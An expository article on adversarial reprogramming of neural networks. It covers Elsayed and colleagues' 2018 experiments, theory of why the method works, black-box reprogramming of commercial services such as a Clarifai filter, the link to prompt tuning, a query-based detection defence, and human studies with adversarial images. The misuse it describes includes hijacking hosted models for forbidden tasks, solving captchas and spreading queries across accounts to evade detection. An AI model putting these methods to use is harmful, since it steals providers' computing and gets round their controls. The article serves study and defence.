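The simplest of the new tasks was counting white squares with black borders. Each picture measured 36 by 36 pixels and contained one to ten squares, each 9 by 9 pixels, placed on a four-by-four grid. The picture took up 1.4% of the combined image, and the program filled the rest.

The first ten ImageNet labels, which have nothing to do with numbers, stood for counts of one to ten squares. "Tench" meant one, "goldfish" two, "white shark" three, "tiger shark" four, and so on up to "ostrich" for ten.

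Early in the frame's training, the classifier might give "tiger shark" a probability of 0.001 for a picture with four squares, which makes the first term of the objective 6.9. The computer adjusts the frame to raise that probability. The next picture might have ten squares, and the same frame has to make "ostrich" more probable. A frame that makes "tiger shark" more probable for every picture does badly on this second one. Over many pictures, the best changes make the label depend on the number of squares.

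After training, the attacker can put a new picture with four squares inside the finished frame and run the combined image through the classifier. If "tiger shark" is the most probable of the 1,000 labels, the attacker looks it up on the list and finds "four".

Elsayed and colleagues trained a separate program for each of six classifiers and tested each program on 100,000 random pictures. Inception v4 miscounted about 10 of them. The least accurate network, ResNet v2 152, miscounted about 2,400.

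These scores are less impressive than they look, because there are only 58,650 ways to place one to ten squares in 16 positions. Training each program used about 5 million to 20 million pictures. If Elsayed and colleagues drew those at random too, nearly every test picture had already appeared in training. The result shows that one frame can make a classifier count correctly for tens of thousands of arrangements, but not that the frame would work on arrangements it wasn't trained on.

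### Reading digits and sorting photographs

Elsayed and colleagues tested the other two tasks on images not used in training, so memorisation cannot explain the scores. For the first, they put MNIST's handwritten digits, which measure 28 by 28 pixels, inside the frame and used the first ten ImageNet labels to stand for the ten digits. For the second, they used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and trucks. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time on either task.

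| Classifier | Counting squares | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 99.93% | 97.53% | 69.11% |
| Inception v4 | 99.99% | 96.46% | 66.83% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 99.94% | 97.44% | 67.19% |
| ResNet v2 152 | 97.63% | 95.34% | 62.10% |
| ResNet v2 101 | 98.43% | 96.64% | 63.01% |
| ResNet v2 50 | 99.66% | 94.96% | 58.58% |

On the digits, training and test accuracy differed by less than 0.6 percentage points for every classifier. On CIFAR-10, the programs did much better than chance but got about a third of the photographs wrong. Elsayed and colleagues compare this with the accuracy of typical fully connected networks, a simple design that does not use information about which pixels are next to each other. They could not tell whether a frame is too limited to do better or a better frame exists but is hard to find.

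The arbitrary list of labels may be part of the problem. In July 2018 the blog post *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming* described an independent attempt with a smaller network, ResNet-18. A program for reading digits reached 96.81%, which supports the original result. For CIFAR-10, the blogger first assigned one arbitrary ImageNet label to each class and reached 61.84%. The blogger then matched each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels to the CIFAR-10 class for which the unmodified network produced it most often, and accuracy rose to 67.63% with less than half as much training. But this version is hardly a new job for the network, because it counted "trailer truck" as a correct answer for a picture of a truck, which the network could already recognise.

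### Does the original training matter?

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether reprogramming worked only because the digits resemble things the classifiers had already learned to recognise in photographs, such as edges and curves. They scrambled the digits' pixels, which removes every line and shape, and trained new programs. For the final version of their paper, they did the same with CIFAR-10. They also tried the original digits on untrained networks with the same designs but random parameters.

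| Classifier | Scrambled digits | Scrambled CIFAR-10 | Ordinary digits, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 97.09% | 55.78% | 45.39% |
| Inception v4 | 97.15% | 56.18% | 18.61% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 96.83% | 55.07% | 11.35% |
| ResNet v2 152 | 96.91% | 56.24% | 10.32% |
| ResNet v2 101 | 96.78% | 56.12% | 17.56% |
| ResNet v2 50 | 97.17% | 56.14% | 93.25% |

Scrambling the MNIST digits made almost no difference to accuracy, and four of the six classifiers did slightly better with it. A resemblance between digits and photographs therefore cannot explain the success on MNIST. Resemblance does seem to help with CIFAR-10, where scrambling lowered accuracy by 2 to 13 points and left all six classifiers at about the same level. The true loss may be larger, because Elsayed and colleagues tuned the training settings for the scrambled CIFAR-10 images but used one standard set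 for the ordinary ones.

Five of the six untrained networks did badly. The two lowest scores, 11.35% and 10.32%, are exactly the shares of 1s and 2s among MNIST's 10,000 test digits, so each of those networks probably gave every picture the same label. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that the original training matters for reprogramming. The blogger's result also suggests this, since an untrained ResNet-18 reached only 44.15%, compared with 97.87% for a trained one with the same input mapping.

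The exception is ResNet v2 50, which reached 93.25% with random parameters, 1.7 points below its trained version. Evidently, a network can be reprogrammed without having learned anything first. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the other random networks may have failed for a simple reason, such as badly scaled starting values, rather than because they lacked useful structure. Englert and Lazić later supported this explanation in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) by reprogramming several kinds of untrained network after adjusting how some of their layers were initialized.

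Adversarial training gave no protection against reprogramming. Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed a version of Inception v3 that had been trained to resist ordinary adversarial examples, and it classified 97.52% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.53% for the standard version. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the program for the resistant model was trained on about 30 million pictures and the other on 24 million. The result makes sense because adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer when a photograph changes slightly, whereas a program replaces nearly the whole image, so there is no original answer to preserve. The test covered only one resistant model and one task, so other defences might still work.

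### Small, faint and hidden programs

A person would easily spot a tiny digit inside a large, brightly patterned frame, so Elsayed and colleagues tried three ways of making the attack less visible, all with Inception v3 and MNIST digits.

The researchers first shrank the program. When it covered only 5% of the pixels, the network still read 83% of the digits correctly. They then let the program cover the full area but limited each pixel value to a small fraction of its normal range, which made the program nearly invisible. The attack still worked, but with lower accuracy.

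Neither change hides the digit itself. For the third test, they scrambled the digit's pixels, so that no shape remained, and spread them among the pixels of the program. They made the result faint and added it to an ordinary ImageNet photograph:

P_X = α · tanh( shuffle(X̃) + W ⊙ shuffle(M) )

X_adv = clip( X_photo + P_X )

"Shuffle" rearranges the pixels in the same way for every digit and for the mask. The number α keeps the change small, and clipping keeps the values within the valid range. The computer then trains W as before. The resulting images look much like the original photograph, and Inception v3 still classified most of the digits hidden in them correctly.

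This is a stronger demonstration than the visible frame, because someone checking the images might not notice the faint pattern. But every digit used the same photograph, and a provider could easily notice a customer who submits almost the same picture thousands of times. Elsayed and colleagues did not test whether a program could work with a different photograph each time, although they suggest that more elaborate ways of hiding the task may be possible.

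### Why the attack fails on a linear model

The three-pixel model that told cats from dogs was linear, and the fast gradient sign method fooled it easily. Reprogramming does not work on such a model. If the picture is x̃ and the program is θ, a linear model computes

score = v₁ · x̃ + v₂ · θ

where v₁ and v₂ are fixed weights. Once the attacker has chosen θ, the second term is the same number for every picture. It can push all the scores up or down, but it has no effect on v₁, which determines how the model treats the picture.

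For example, a rule might take two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and output 1 when a + b + θ is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The attacker can choose only θ.

| a | b | Output with θ = −0.5 | Output with θ = −1.5 | "a but not b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With θ = −0.5 the rule computes "a or b", and with θ = −1.5 it computes "a and b". The attacker has only moved the threshold, although the result looks like reprogramming. No value of θ gives "a but not b", because the second and third rows have the same sum, 1 + θ, and therefore the same output. An output mapping that swaps 0 and 1 would add "neither" and "not both", but those two rows would still have the same output.

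One nonlinear component is enough to change this. Suppose the rule outputs 1 when

a + b − 2 · max(0, b − θ) > 0.5

With θ = 1, the part with "max" is always 0, and the rule computes "a or b". With θ = 0, that part equals b, so the left side becomes a − b and the rule computes "a but not b". The attacker has switched the effective weight of b from +1 to −1 without changing any of the rule's own numbers.

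Deep networks contain many such components. Adding a fixed pattern to the input has the same effect as changing the first layer's biases, the constants it adds to its weighted sums. In a linear network, this would only shift the final scores, but in a nonlinear one it can change how later layers respond to the picture. This argument shows that reprogramming requires nonlinearity, but not that nonlinearity is sufficient. All six untrained networks were also nonlinear, and five of them did badly.

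### Stolen computing and forbidden tasks

Elsayed and colleagues worried mainly about people misusing models that companies run for the public. Their most direct example is theft of computing. A spammer could use the image classifier behind an online photo service to solve captchas, the picture puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups, and then open accounts in bulk. The spammer would only have to add the program to each puzzle and look up the answer, and the photo service would do nearly all the calculation.

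"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" describes another major danger, that someone might use a provider's model for a task the provider forbids. It also mentions turning AI assistants into spies or spam bots. The idea has precedents in computer security. In parasitic computing, someone exploits the rules by which computers communicate to make other people's machines do calculations. Security researchers also call a program a "weird machine" if carefully chosen inputs can make it run arbitrary code. Adversarial reprogramming is more limited, since it works only inside the neural network and gives the attacker no access to the computer that runs it.

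Elsayed and colleagues tested only image classifiers, on tasks no harder than CIFAR-10, but they were also concerned about other networks, especially recurrent ones. These process a sequence step by step and keep a memory, and some can in principle carry out any computation. An attacker who found inputs for a few basic operations, such as adding one to a counter, could combine them into arbitrary programs.

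It is also doubtful that stealing computation this way would benefit an attacker. The square-counting program for Inception v3 needed about 20 million training pictures, all of which the attacker has to run through their own copy of the network. The theft is worthwhile only if they then process a very large number of pictures at someone else's expense. A small network that anyone can train with little computation also classifies MNIST digits more accurately than any of the reprogrammed classifiers. Solving captchas would be more useful to an attacker, but Elsayed and colleagues did not test this.

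The biggest practical obstacle in 2018 was that training a program required the model's parameters. Someone who has those can usually run the model on their own computer or retrain it for the new task, so the attack makes most sense against a company that hosts a publicly available model. A program trained on a similar model may not work on the target. AlexNet, an older network, labelled almost every digit "jigsaw puzzle" when the blogger gave it a program made for ResNet-18. The program also failed on two larger ResNets, and on ResNet-18 itself when the blogger photographed one of the images with a phone. These tests were informal, but they fit Elsayed and colleagues' observation that their own programs looked clearly different for Inception and ResNet networks.

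Later researchers removed the need for access to the model's parameters. According to *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), an attacker can train a program just by querying the model. By then many people were using the method for legitimate purposes. In *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) treat it as an efficient way to adapt large models to new tasks.

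## Why does reprogramming work, and what did it lead to?

Reprogramming works when one fixed pattern can push many pictures towards their correct labels, but no theory yet reliably predicts which networks allow this. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that bad scaling caused most of their failures on untrained networks, and later experiments support this. It is less clear whether those networks had no good programs or the training procedure could not find them. Researchers have since turned the attack into a way of reusing models, closely related to the learned prompts that now steer language models.

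### When one pattern suits many pictures

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, started from a linear approximation. A small program δ changes the loss on picture i by about δ · gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of that picture's loss with respect to the pixel values in the frame. The average change over all the pictures is therefore δ · g, where g is the average gradient. If each value in the program must lie between −1 and 1, the best program is

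δ = −sign(g)

and it lowers the average loss by ‖g‖₁, the sum of the sizes of the entries in g. This is the fast gradient sign method applied to a whole collection of pictures.

The program can achieve little if the pictures need opposite changes. Zheng and colleagues measure this with the gradient alignment

r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of ‖gᵢ‖₁)

which is 1 if nothing cancels and 0 if everything does. Suppose the frame has two pixel values. Two pictures with gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) have an average gradient of (3, 0), so r is 3/4. If the gradients are (3, 1) and (−3, 1), the average is (0, 1) and r is only 1/4.

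They then tried 14 combinations of network, original task and new task. The table shows those for AlexNet.

| Original training | New task | Accuracy | r before optimising | r after optimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | 97.2% | 19.3% | 19.4% |
| ImageNet | MNIST digits | 90.1% | 29.0% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.0% | 13.6% | 11.3% |
| MNIST digits | Chinese digits | 49.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% |
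| Chinese digits | MNIST digits | 21.8% | 92.1% | 5.3% |
| None | MNIST digits | 20.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| None | Chinese digits | 28.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% |

Zheng and colleagues expected that a network trained on Chinese digits would be easy to reprogram for MNIST digits, because both tasks involve reading handwriting. This failed, but networks trained on photographs of animals and objects could be reprogrammed to read both kinds of digit. They argue that a network trained on a small, simple dataset computes a function too simple to be useful for much else.

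Across all 14 combinations, accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the alignment measured after optimisation. The alignment measured beforehand had no significant relation to accuracy, and its two highest values came from combinations where reprogramming failed. Englert and Lazić object that the correlation after optimisation is unsurprising and hard to use for prediction, since by then the attacker already knows whether the program works. This is a serious weakness in a theory meant to predict success or failure. The linear approximation can't be the full explanation, because nobody can reprogram a purely linear classifier.

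### Programs for untrained networks

Englert and Lazić proved that good programs exist for some networks with random parameters. Their theorem covers networks with two layers, which compute

output = a₁ · max(0, w₁ · x) + … + aₖ · max(0, wₖ · x)

Here x is a picture made of d numbers, and each of the k hidden units has random weights wⱼ and aⱼ. The sign of the output gives the class. The new task has two classes, a fixed pattern of light and dark pixels and its negative. Noise flips each pixel with probability 1/2 − τ, so a smaller τ makes the task harder.

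The theorem requires k to be at most d. As the pictures grow, τ must shrink more slowly than 1/√k, and the length of x (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) must grow more slowly than d/√k. Under these conditions, and for large enough d, some program achieves an expected accuracy as close to 100% as one likes.

The proof works by switching off the units that get in the way. A toy network with three pixels and three units shows the idea:

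output = max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₂) − 2 · max(0, x₃)

Class A is the picture (1, 1, 1), which should give a positive output, and class B is (−1, −1, −1), which should give a negative one.

| Picture | Output without a program | Output after adding (0, 0, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 1 − 0 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Class B | 0 − 1 − 0 = −1 | 0 − 1 − 0 = −1 |

Without the program, the network gives the same answer for both pictures. The program keeps the third unit at zero, and the other two units then separate the classes. In a random network every unit depends on every pixel, so the attacker has to solve k equations to set each unit's level separately. That is possible when the picture has at least k adjustable numbers, so k must not exceed d.

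This result is only weak evidence about large trained networks, which have many layers and are used for harder tasks. It also shows only that a program exists, not that a gradient search would find it, because the proof constructs the program by solving equations. But Englert and Lazić also proved that the accuracy of reprogramming can fall to the level of guessing when a two-layer network is trained for an unlimited time on data whose classes are very cleanly separated. Ordinary photographs are unlikely to be separated that cleanly. The researchers left tests of long training on real networks to future work.

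Englert and Lazić's experiments are more relevant to the question from 2018. Modern image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so by default these layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić ran one batch of 50 pure-noise images through each random network to let the layers record their averages, then froze the network. They also stretched each digit to full size and blended it into the program with a weight of about 4.6%.

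Five of the six untrained networks then classified 88.8% to 91.8% of MNIST digits correctly, and the sixth, ResNet-152V2, classified 72.0% correctly. The best score came from an EfficientNet, a type of network that had scored only 11.8% in Zheng and colleagues' untrained version. Trained networks still do better. The experiment cannot show whether good programs already existed for the badly scaled networks, because recording the averages changes the network as well as the search.

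### Surnames, film reviews and DNA

A text classifier takes words or letters as input, so a frame of coloured pixels can't reprogram it. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) used a learned substitution table instead. The table replaces each word or letter in the new task with one from the target model's vocabulary, based on a window of five neighbouring positions.

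In one case, the target model sorted questions by the kind of answer they need, and the attacker used it to identify the origin of surnames. The table turned "Hong" into "sport cremat substance university is off". The model classified this as a question about an entity, the label the attacker had assigned to "Korean".

Neekhara and colleagues also tried a black-box version, in which the attacker sees only the model's chosen label and adjusts the table by trial and error. Three of their 15 combinations appear below.

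| Model and original task | New task | Full access | Labels only | Untrained model, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, questions | Surnames, 5 origins | 97.03% | 80.96% | 44.33% |
| Bidirectional LSTM, surnames | Questions, 6 types | 97.15% | 94.96% | 80.01% |
| Convolutional network, film reviews | Arabic tweets, positive or negative | 87.00% | 84.00% | 84.25% |

(An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence step by step.) To check whether the table alone could explain the accuracy, they trained a small one-layer network with the same five-position window directly on each new task. It reached only 71.51% on surnames, 83.77% on questions and 74.75% on tweets. The target models therefore contributed to the accuracy, though training them had added less than three points in the last row of the results table.

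Three years later, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, used image classifiers to classify text and DNA. Their program turns each word, or each letter of a DNA sequence, into a learned square of coloured pixels and arranges the squares in sequence to form an image. They assigned ten ImageNet labels to each possible answer. These are the results for ResNet-50, beside those for the best neural network they trained from scratch for each task and a simple classifier that counts words or short sequences.

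| Task | Reprogrammed ResNet-50 | Untrained ResNet-50, reprogrammed | Best network trained from scratch | Best counting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 93.29% | 68.50% | 95.94% | 92.93% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 85.60% | 81.08% | 90.02% | 88.52% |
| News topics | 89.88% | 82.37% | 92.09% | 90.92% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 96.31% | 30.12% | 98.09% | 97.16% |
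| Gene splice junctions | 94.48% | 48.57% | 93.26% | 72.24% |
| DNA wrapped around a protein | 78.16% | 73.00% | 86.84% | 78.89% |

The four text results are weak evidence that an image network can process language, because counting words does about as well. The most convincing case is splice junctions, where counting reaches only 72.24%, so the order of the letters matters, and the reprogrammed network still beats a network trained for the task. But the program now contains at least 768 learned numbers for every word or letter instead of a single fixed pattern, so it can do more of the computation than the 2018 frame could.

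### Medical images and paid services

Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, presented reprogramming openly as a useful tool. Hospitals often have few labelled images, and a company may sell access to a good model without revealing its parameters. Without those parameters nobody can compute the gradient directly, so Tsai and colleagues estimated it. They made q small random changes U₁, …, U_q to the program's adjustable numbers W, and measured how much each one changed the loss f:

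estimated gradient = average of b · [ f(W + βUⱼ) − f(W) ] / β · Uⱼ

β sets the size of the test changes, and b scales the result. Each step moves the program in the direction of changes that lower the loss and away from changes that raise it. Each training picture requires q + 1 queries per step.

They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's own parameters to the new data. The figures are for ResNet-50.

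| Task | Reprogramming, queries only | Reprogramming, full access | Fine-tuning | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism, from maps of brain activity | 70.33% | 72.99% | 52.88% | 51.55% |
| Diabetic eye disease, 5 grades | 79.33% | 80.48% | 76.63% | 73.44% |
| Skin lesions, 7 types | 81.71% | 82.05% | 76.90% | 72.10% |

Estimating the gradient reduced accuracy only slightly, which is a strong result. Reprogramming's advantage over fine-tuning is less certain. On the autism task, fine-tuning did hardly better than chance, while an earlier specialised method had reached 69.40%, so the fine-tuned model was a weak baseline. In the skin data, about 70% of the original pictures belong to one type. If the test pictures kept that proportion, always naming that type would score nearly as well as training from scratch. Zheng and colleagues suggest that reprogramming does well with scarce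 data because a program has far fewer trainable parameters than a network.

Tsai and colleagues also reprogrammed commercial services, including a content filter from the company Clarifai that sorts pictures into "safe" and four unsafe categories such as "gore" and "drugs". After 23,800 queries costing $23.04, the filter classified the autism data with 67.32% accuracy. A traffic sign classifier they built with a Microsoft service reached about 68% for $20.46. The test groups averaged only about 104 people, so chance could move these scores by roughly nine points either way. Such a tool is unsuitable for diagnosing patients, but the experiment shows that an outsider can repurpose a model without seeing its internals.

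### Learned prompts for language models

Prompt tuning keeps a language model's parameters fixed and learns a few extra inputs that adapt it to a task. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. The learned inputs are also lists of numbers, but they need not match the embedding of any real word.

One version, *WARP* (Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May, 2021), takes its name, short for "Word-level Adversarial ReProgramming", from the 2018 attack and cites Elsayed and colleagues as its inspiration. To judge whether a film review is positive, the method puts learned embeddings around the review and adds a blank for the model to fill in. It also learns one embedding for each possible answer and chooses the answer whose embedding best matches the model's prediction for the blank. As with the frame in the 2018 attack, training changes only what surrounds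 the original input.

They tested the method on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, using a model called RoBERTa. The averages below cover eight tasks.

| What is trained | Trained parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 355 million | 88.9 |
| Adapters, small layers added inside the model | 3 million | 88.3 |
| Learned prompt, with a head start from a related task on three of the eight tasks | Under 25,000 | 86.4 |
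| 20 prompt embeddings | Under 25,000 | 84.8 |
| 8 prompt embeddings | Under 11,000 | 82.1 |
| Answer embeddings only | At most 3,072 | 72.4 |

On the official test, the gap to the fully trained model was wider, at 81.6 against 88.1. The 81.6 includes a ninth task on which Hambardzumyan and colleagues always gave the most common answer, so it probably exaggerates the difference.

Reprogramming was a direct source for WARP, but other forms of prompt tuning seem to have arisen separately. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a similar method by Li and Liang, also from 2021, as parallel work. They trace the idea of steering a model with special words to translation systems from 2016, which used them to select the output language or level of politeness.

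### Are these methods one family?

Ye and colleagues argue that reprogramming, prompt tuning and ordinary written prompts are all forms of one method. In their definition, a fixed model f becomes

f′ = O ∘ f ∘ I

where I changes the input or the signals inside the model, and O translates the output. Elsayed and colleagues' two mappings have exactly this form. So does visual prompting, in which researchers learn a pattern to overlay on an image, and which is reprogramming under another name.

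| | Reprogramming | Prompt tuning | Written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the added input learned? | Yes | Yes | No, a person writes it |
| Where does it enter? | Input or embeddings | Embeddings or deeper layers | Input |
| Does the output need translating? | Usually | Sometimes | Often not |

The methods do share a form, and recognizing it helps researchers see when they have invented the same thing twice. But the definition is so broad that nearly any way of adapting a model without changing its original parameters would qualify. Ye and colleagues even include systems that look up documents and add them to a prompt, and some methods that insert new trained layers inside the model.

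Although these methods share a formula, the success of one is not strong evidence about why another works. Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious why a network trained on photographs should read digits when someone puts a particular frame around them. Many language tasks, by contrast, can be restated as predicting a missing word, which is what the model learned to do. A written request to summarise an article uses this training directly. In reprogramming, "tiger shark" means "four squares" only because the attacker chose that meaning.

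Ye and colleagues also emphasise efficiency. In 2025, they showed that adapting one image model to satellite pictures by reprogramming trains fewer parameters than most kinds of fine-tuning. That comparison leaves out accuracy, and the number of trained parameters is a poor measure of computing time, because every training step still runs the whole model. WARP trains about 14,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, but each pass through the data is only 2.5 to 3 times faster. The saving in storage is much larger, because one copy of the model can serve many tasks.

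### Stealing computation

The fear in 2018 was that attackers would run their own tasks on other people's models. The Clarifai and Microsoft experiments show that this is technically possible, but Tsai and colleagues' figures show why it may not be profitable. The queries used to train the program cost about one to two dollars per thousand, and classifying each picture afterwards takes another query. An attacker would need a free service or many free accounts to avoid these charges.

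*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* tested a defence that would make accounts the attacker's main expense. Estimating a gradient requires many nearly identical queries, so the defence stores each user's queries and blocks the account when a new query is too close to the 50 most similar earlier ones. The researchers set the threshold to flag about 0.1% of ordinary queries.

Reprogramming AlexNet to grade eye disease took 110,400 queries and triggered 1,810 detections, so the attacker would have needed about 1,800 accounts. Preparing the program on a different network first greatly reduced the number of queries and accounts needed. The lowest numbers were for a program that classified skin lesions, which needed 4,680 queries and 73 accounts and reached 75.86% accuracy. The researchers did not test an attacker who knows about the defence and deliberately varies the queries, and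 they assumed unlimited memory for storing queries.

All of these attacks were experiments. The detection study and both papers by Neekhara and colleagues describe theft as something an attacker could do, but none cites a real case.

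## Do adversarial images fool people who see them only briefly?

Adversarial images sometimes fool people who see them only briefly, though far less often than they fool classifiers. In February 2018, Elsayed and colleagues reported an experiment in which 38 people saw altered pictures for about a fifteenth of a second. The alterations caused people to make more mistakes. When neither of the available answers was right, people also tended to choose the one the researchers had aimed for.

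Elsayed and colleagues thought either outcome would be useful. If the human brain resisted these attacks, that would prove resistance is possible and might suggest how to build it into a model. If the brain could be fooled, researchers might do better to design systems that stay secure even when one of their parts fails.

### Attacking a brain without its gradient

Nobody knows the brain's parameters, so researchers can't compute the gradient that would show which pixels to brighten so that a person sees a dog instead of a cat. Estimating the gradient by trial and error, as attackers do with online services, would probably take thousands of answers from the same person.

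Elsayed and colleagues relied on transfer instead. They attacked ten models at once and treated the brain as one more model that the images might fool. Some evidence suggested this might work. Activity in the deeper layers of image networks predicts activity in the primate visual system, and attacks that work under many conditions sometimes look meaningful to people. The toaster patch, for example, has toaster-like features.

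The team took photographs from ImageNet and merged its narrow classes into six familiar ones, grouped in three pairs: cats and dogs ("pets"), spiders and snakes ("hazard"), and broccoli and cabbage ("vegetables"). A model's probability for "dog" was the sum of its probabilities for all the dog classes.

For each picture, the computer looked for a perturbation that would make ten ImageNet models give the other answer in the pair. It minimised

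J(X) = −log P(target | X)

P(y | X) ∝ exp( average over the ten models of log Pₖ(y | X) )

where Pₖ is the probability from model k, and the symbol ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to one. The average gives every model a say, so a change that moves only one of them achieves little. The attack itself was the iterative method from the printing experiment, with steps of 2 levels and a chosen target class. The team then kept only the pictures that fooled all ten models.

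They also tried to make the models see more as people do. The eye sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so a delicate pattern at the edge of a picture could fool a network without having any effect on a person. Elsayed and colleagues therefore put a "retinal layer" in front of each model, which blurs the picture more towards its edges. For a point at distance r from the centre of a picture viewed from distance d, the angle from the centre of gaze is

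θ = arctan(r / d)

The subjects sat 61 centimetres from a picture 15.24 centimetres wide, so the middle of each side was about 7 degrees from the centre and each corner about 10 degrees. The layer removes detail finer than a limit that grows in proportion to this angle, up to a maximum. The researchers took the limits from measurements of macaques. Because the attack's gradient passes through this layer, the attack tends to produce coarser patterns near the edges, which a person has some chance of seeing.

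The blur may not have suited all ten models equally well. Only five of them were trained with the blur in place, according to the appendix of an earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018).

### Why a brief glimpse?

The ten models are feedforward networks, in which signals pass through the layers once, from input to output. The visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than feedforward ones, and people move their eyes around a scene. Showing a picture very briefly and then covering it with a meaningless pattern, called a mask, leaves little time for feedback or eye movements. Elsayed and colleagues expected this to make human vision work more like the models.

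The review *The power of the feed-forward sweep* (VanRullen, 2008) describes an experiment in which people had to react quickly to the letter P. On some trials, the P appeared for 26 milliseconds, and then another letter replaced it for the same time. People were aware only of the second letter, but their fastest reactions were the same as if only the P had appeared. VanRullen concludes that a single forward pass through the visual system is enough for crude recognition, while awareness probably needs feedback.

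More recent brain recordings support the general idea. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (Xie, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compared pictures followed by a mask after a gap of 17 milliseconds with pictures where the gap was 600 milliseconds. Information about the picture appeared in the brain after about 70 milliseconds, and feedback and sideways connections began to change it after about 100.

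These timings suggest that the 2018 experiment reduced feedback without eliminating it. Its masks appeared 63 or 71 milliseconds after the picture. If a mask takes as long as a picture to register in the brain, it would have registered after roughly 135 milliseconds, when feedback had already started. Researchers also disagree about how masks work. *Beyond core object recognition* (2019) lists three explanations, and in one the mask disrupts the forward signal itself.

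Brief viewing also had a more practical purpose, which was to make small changes in accuracy easier to measure. People with plenty of time would get nearly every picture right, so a weak effect would not show up in their scores. People who get only a glimpse make some mistakes even with clean pictures.

### The task and the four conditions

Each subject sat in a dimmed room and looked at a cross in the middle of a high-refresh-rate screen. A picture replaced the cross for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, and ten high-contrast random patterns followed for 20 milliseconds each. The subject then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Each session used one of the three pairs, and each subject completed between 140 and 950 trials.

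A reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues asked whether people might have pressed the wrong button, because the researchers assigned the buttons at random in each session. The final version explains that the buttons had labels beside them and that subjects first practised with feedback. Such mistakes would also be about equally common in every condition, so they could hide an effect but would be unlikely to create one.

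| Condition | What the subject saw | ε | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | An ordinary picture, such as a cat | – | Measures the mistakes that a brief glimpse causes by itself |
| Adversarial | The cat, altered so that models answer "dog" | 32 | Tests the attack |
| Flipped | The cat, with the same perturbation turned upside down | 32 | Shows whether any pattern of this kind would do as much harm |
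| Neither class | For example an airplane, altered towards "cat" or "dog" | 40 | Shows whether the perturbation affects which wrong answer people choose |

The flipped condition is a good control because it keeps the strength and texture of the perturbation and changes only how it lines up with the picture. But it can't rule out that an adversarial pattern might damage the outlines of a particular cat, which the flipped pattern would miss, without making the cat look more like a dog. The fourth condition rules this out because damage alone would make an airplane harder to recognise but would not make people prefer "dog" to "cat".

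The changes were visible on the screen, and their limit was two to two and a half times the largest limit in the 2016 printing experiment. Before adding the perturbation, the researchers compressed the clean pictures' pixel values into the range from 40 to 215 so that none would end up below 0 or above 255. A change of 32 levels is 18% of the compressed range. They chose large changes to make an effect more likely, but kept them small enough that someone with unlimited time would still name the right animal or vegetable.

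They also removed pictures that subjects could classify by colour or brightness alone. In the pets group, for instance, they left out pictures with large green lawns, because these nearly always showed dogs.

### The effect on models

Before testing people, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested the images on two models that had not been used to make them, an ordinary ResNet and an Inception v3 with adversarial training. The accuracy figures are in the slides for their 2018 talk *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human*.

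| Test model | Pictures | Pets | Hazard | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet V2 50 | Clean | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| | Flipped | 93% | 91% | 85% |
| | Adversarial | 8.7% | 9.4% | 13% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | Clean | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| | Flipped | 95% | 92% | 94% |
| | Adversarial | 6.0% | 6.9% | 17% |

The attacks made these models give the intended wrong answer between 57% and 89% of the time. This transfer is strong, but it was probably easier to achieve than it sounds, because the ten original models included other versions of both designs.

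The paper also reports that the flipped perturbations changed the test models' predictions on fewer than 1.5% of images. This figure appears to count only changes to the other class in the pair. The flipped perturbations lowered overall accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, but they are still a fair control because the properly aligned perturbations had a much larger effect.

### The effect on people

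When a picture belonged to neither class, subjects chose the targeted answer more than half the time in all three image groups, and chance cannot easily explain the excess. This is the most informative result of the experiment, because only the perturbation favoured one answer over the other. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for vegetables.

Subjects had to choose between two wrong answers, so even a faint hint could determine their choice without anyone seeing a dog in the airplane. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, a later critique of claims that people and machines agree about such images, argues that the agreement depends heavily on which answers people can choose from.

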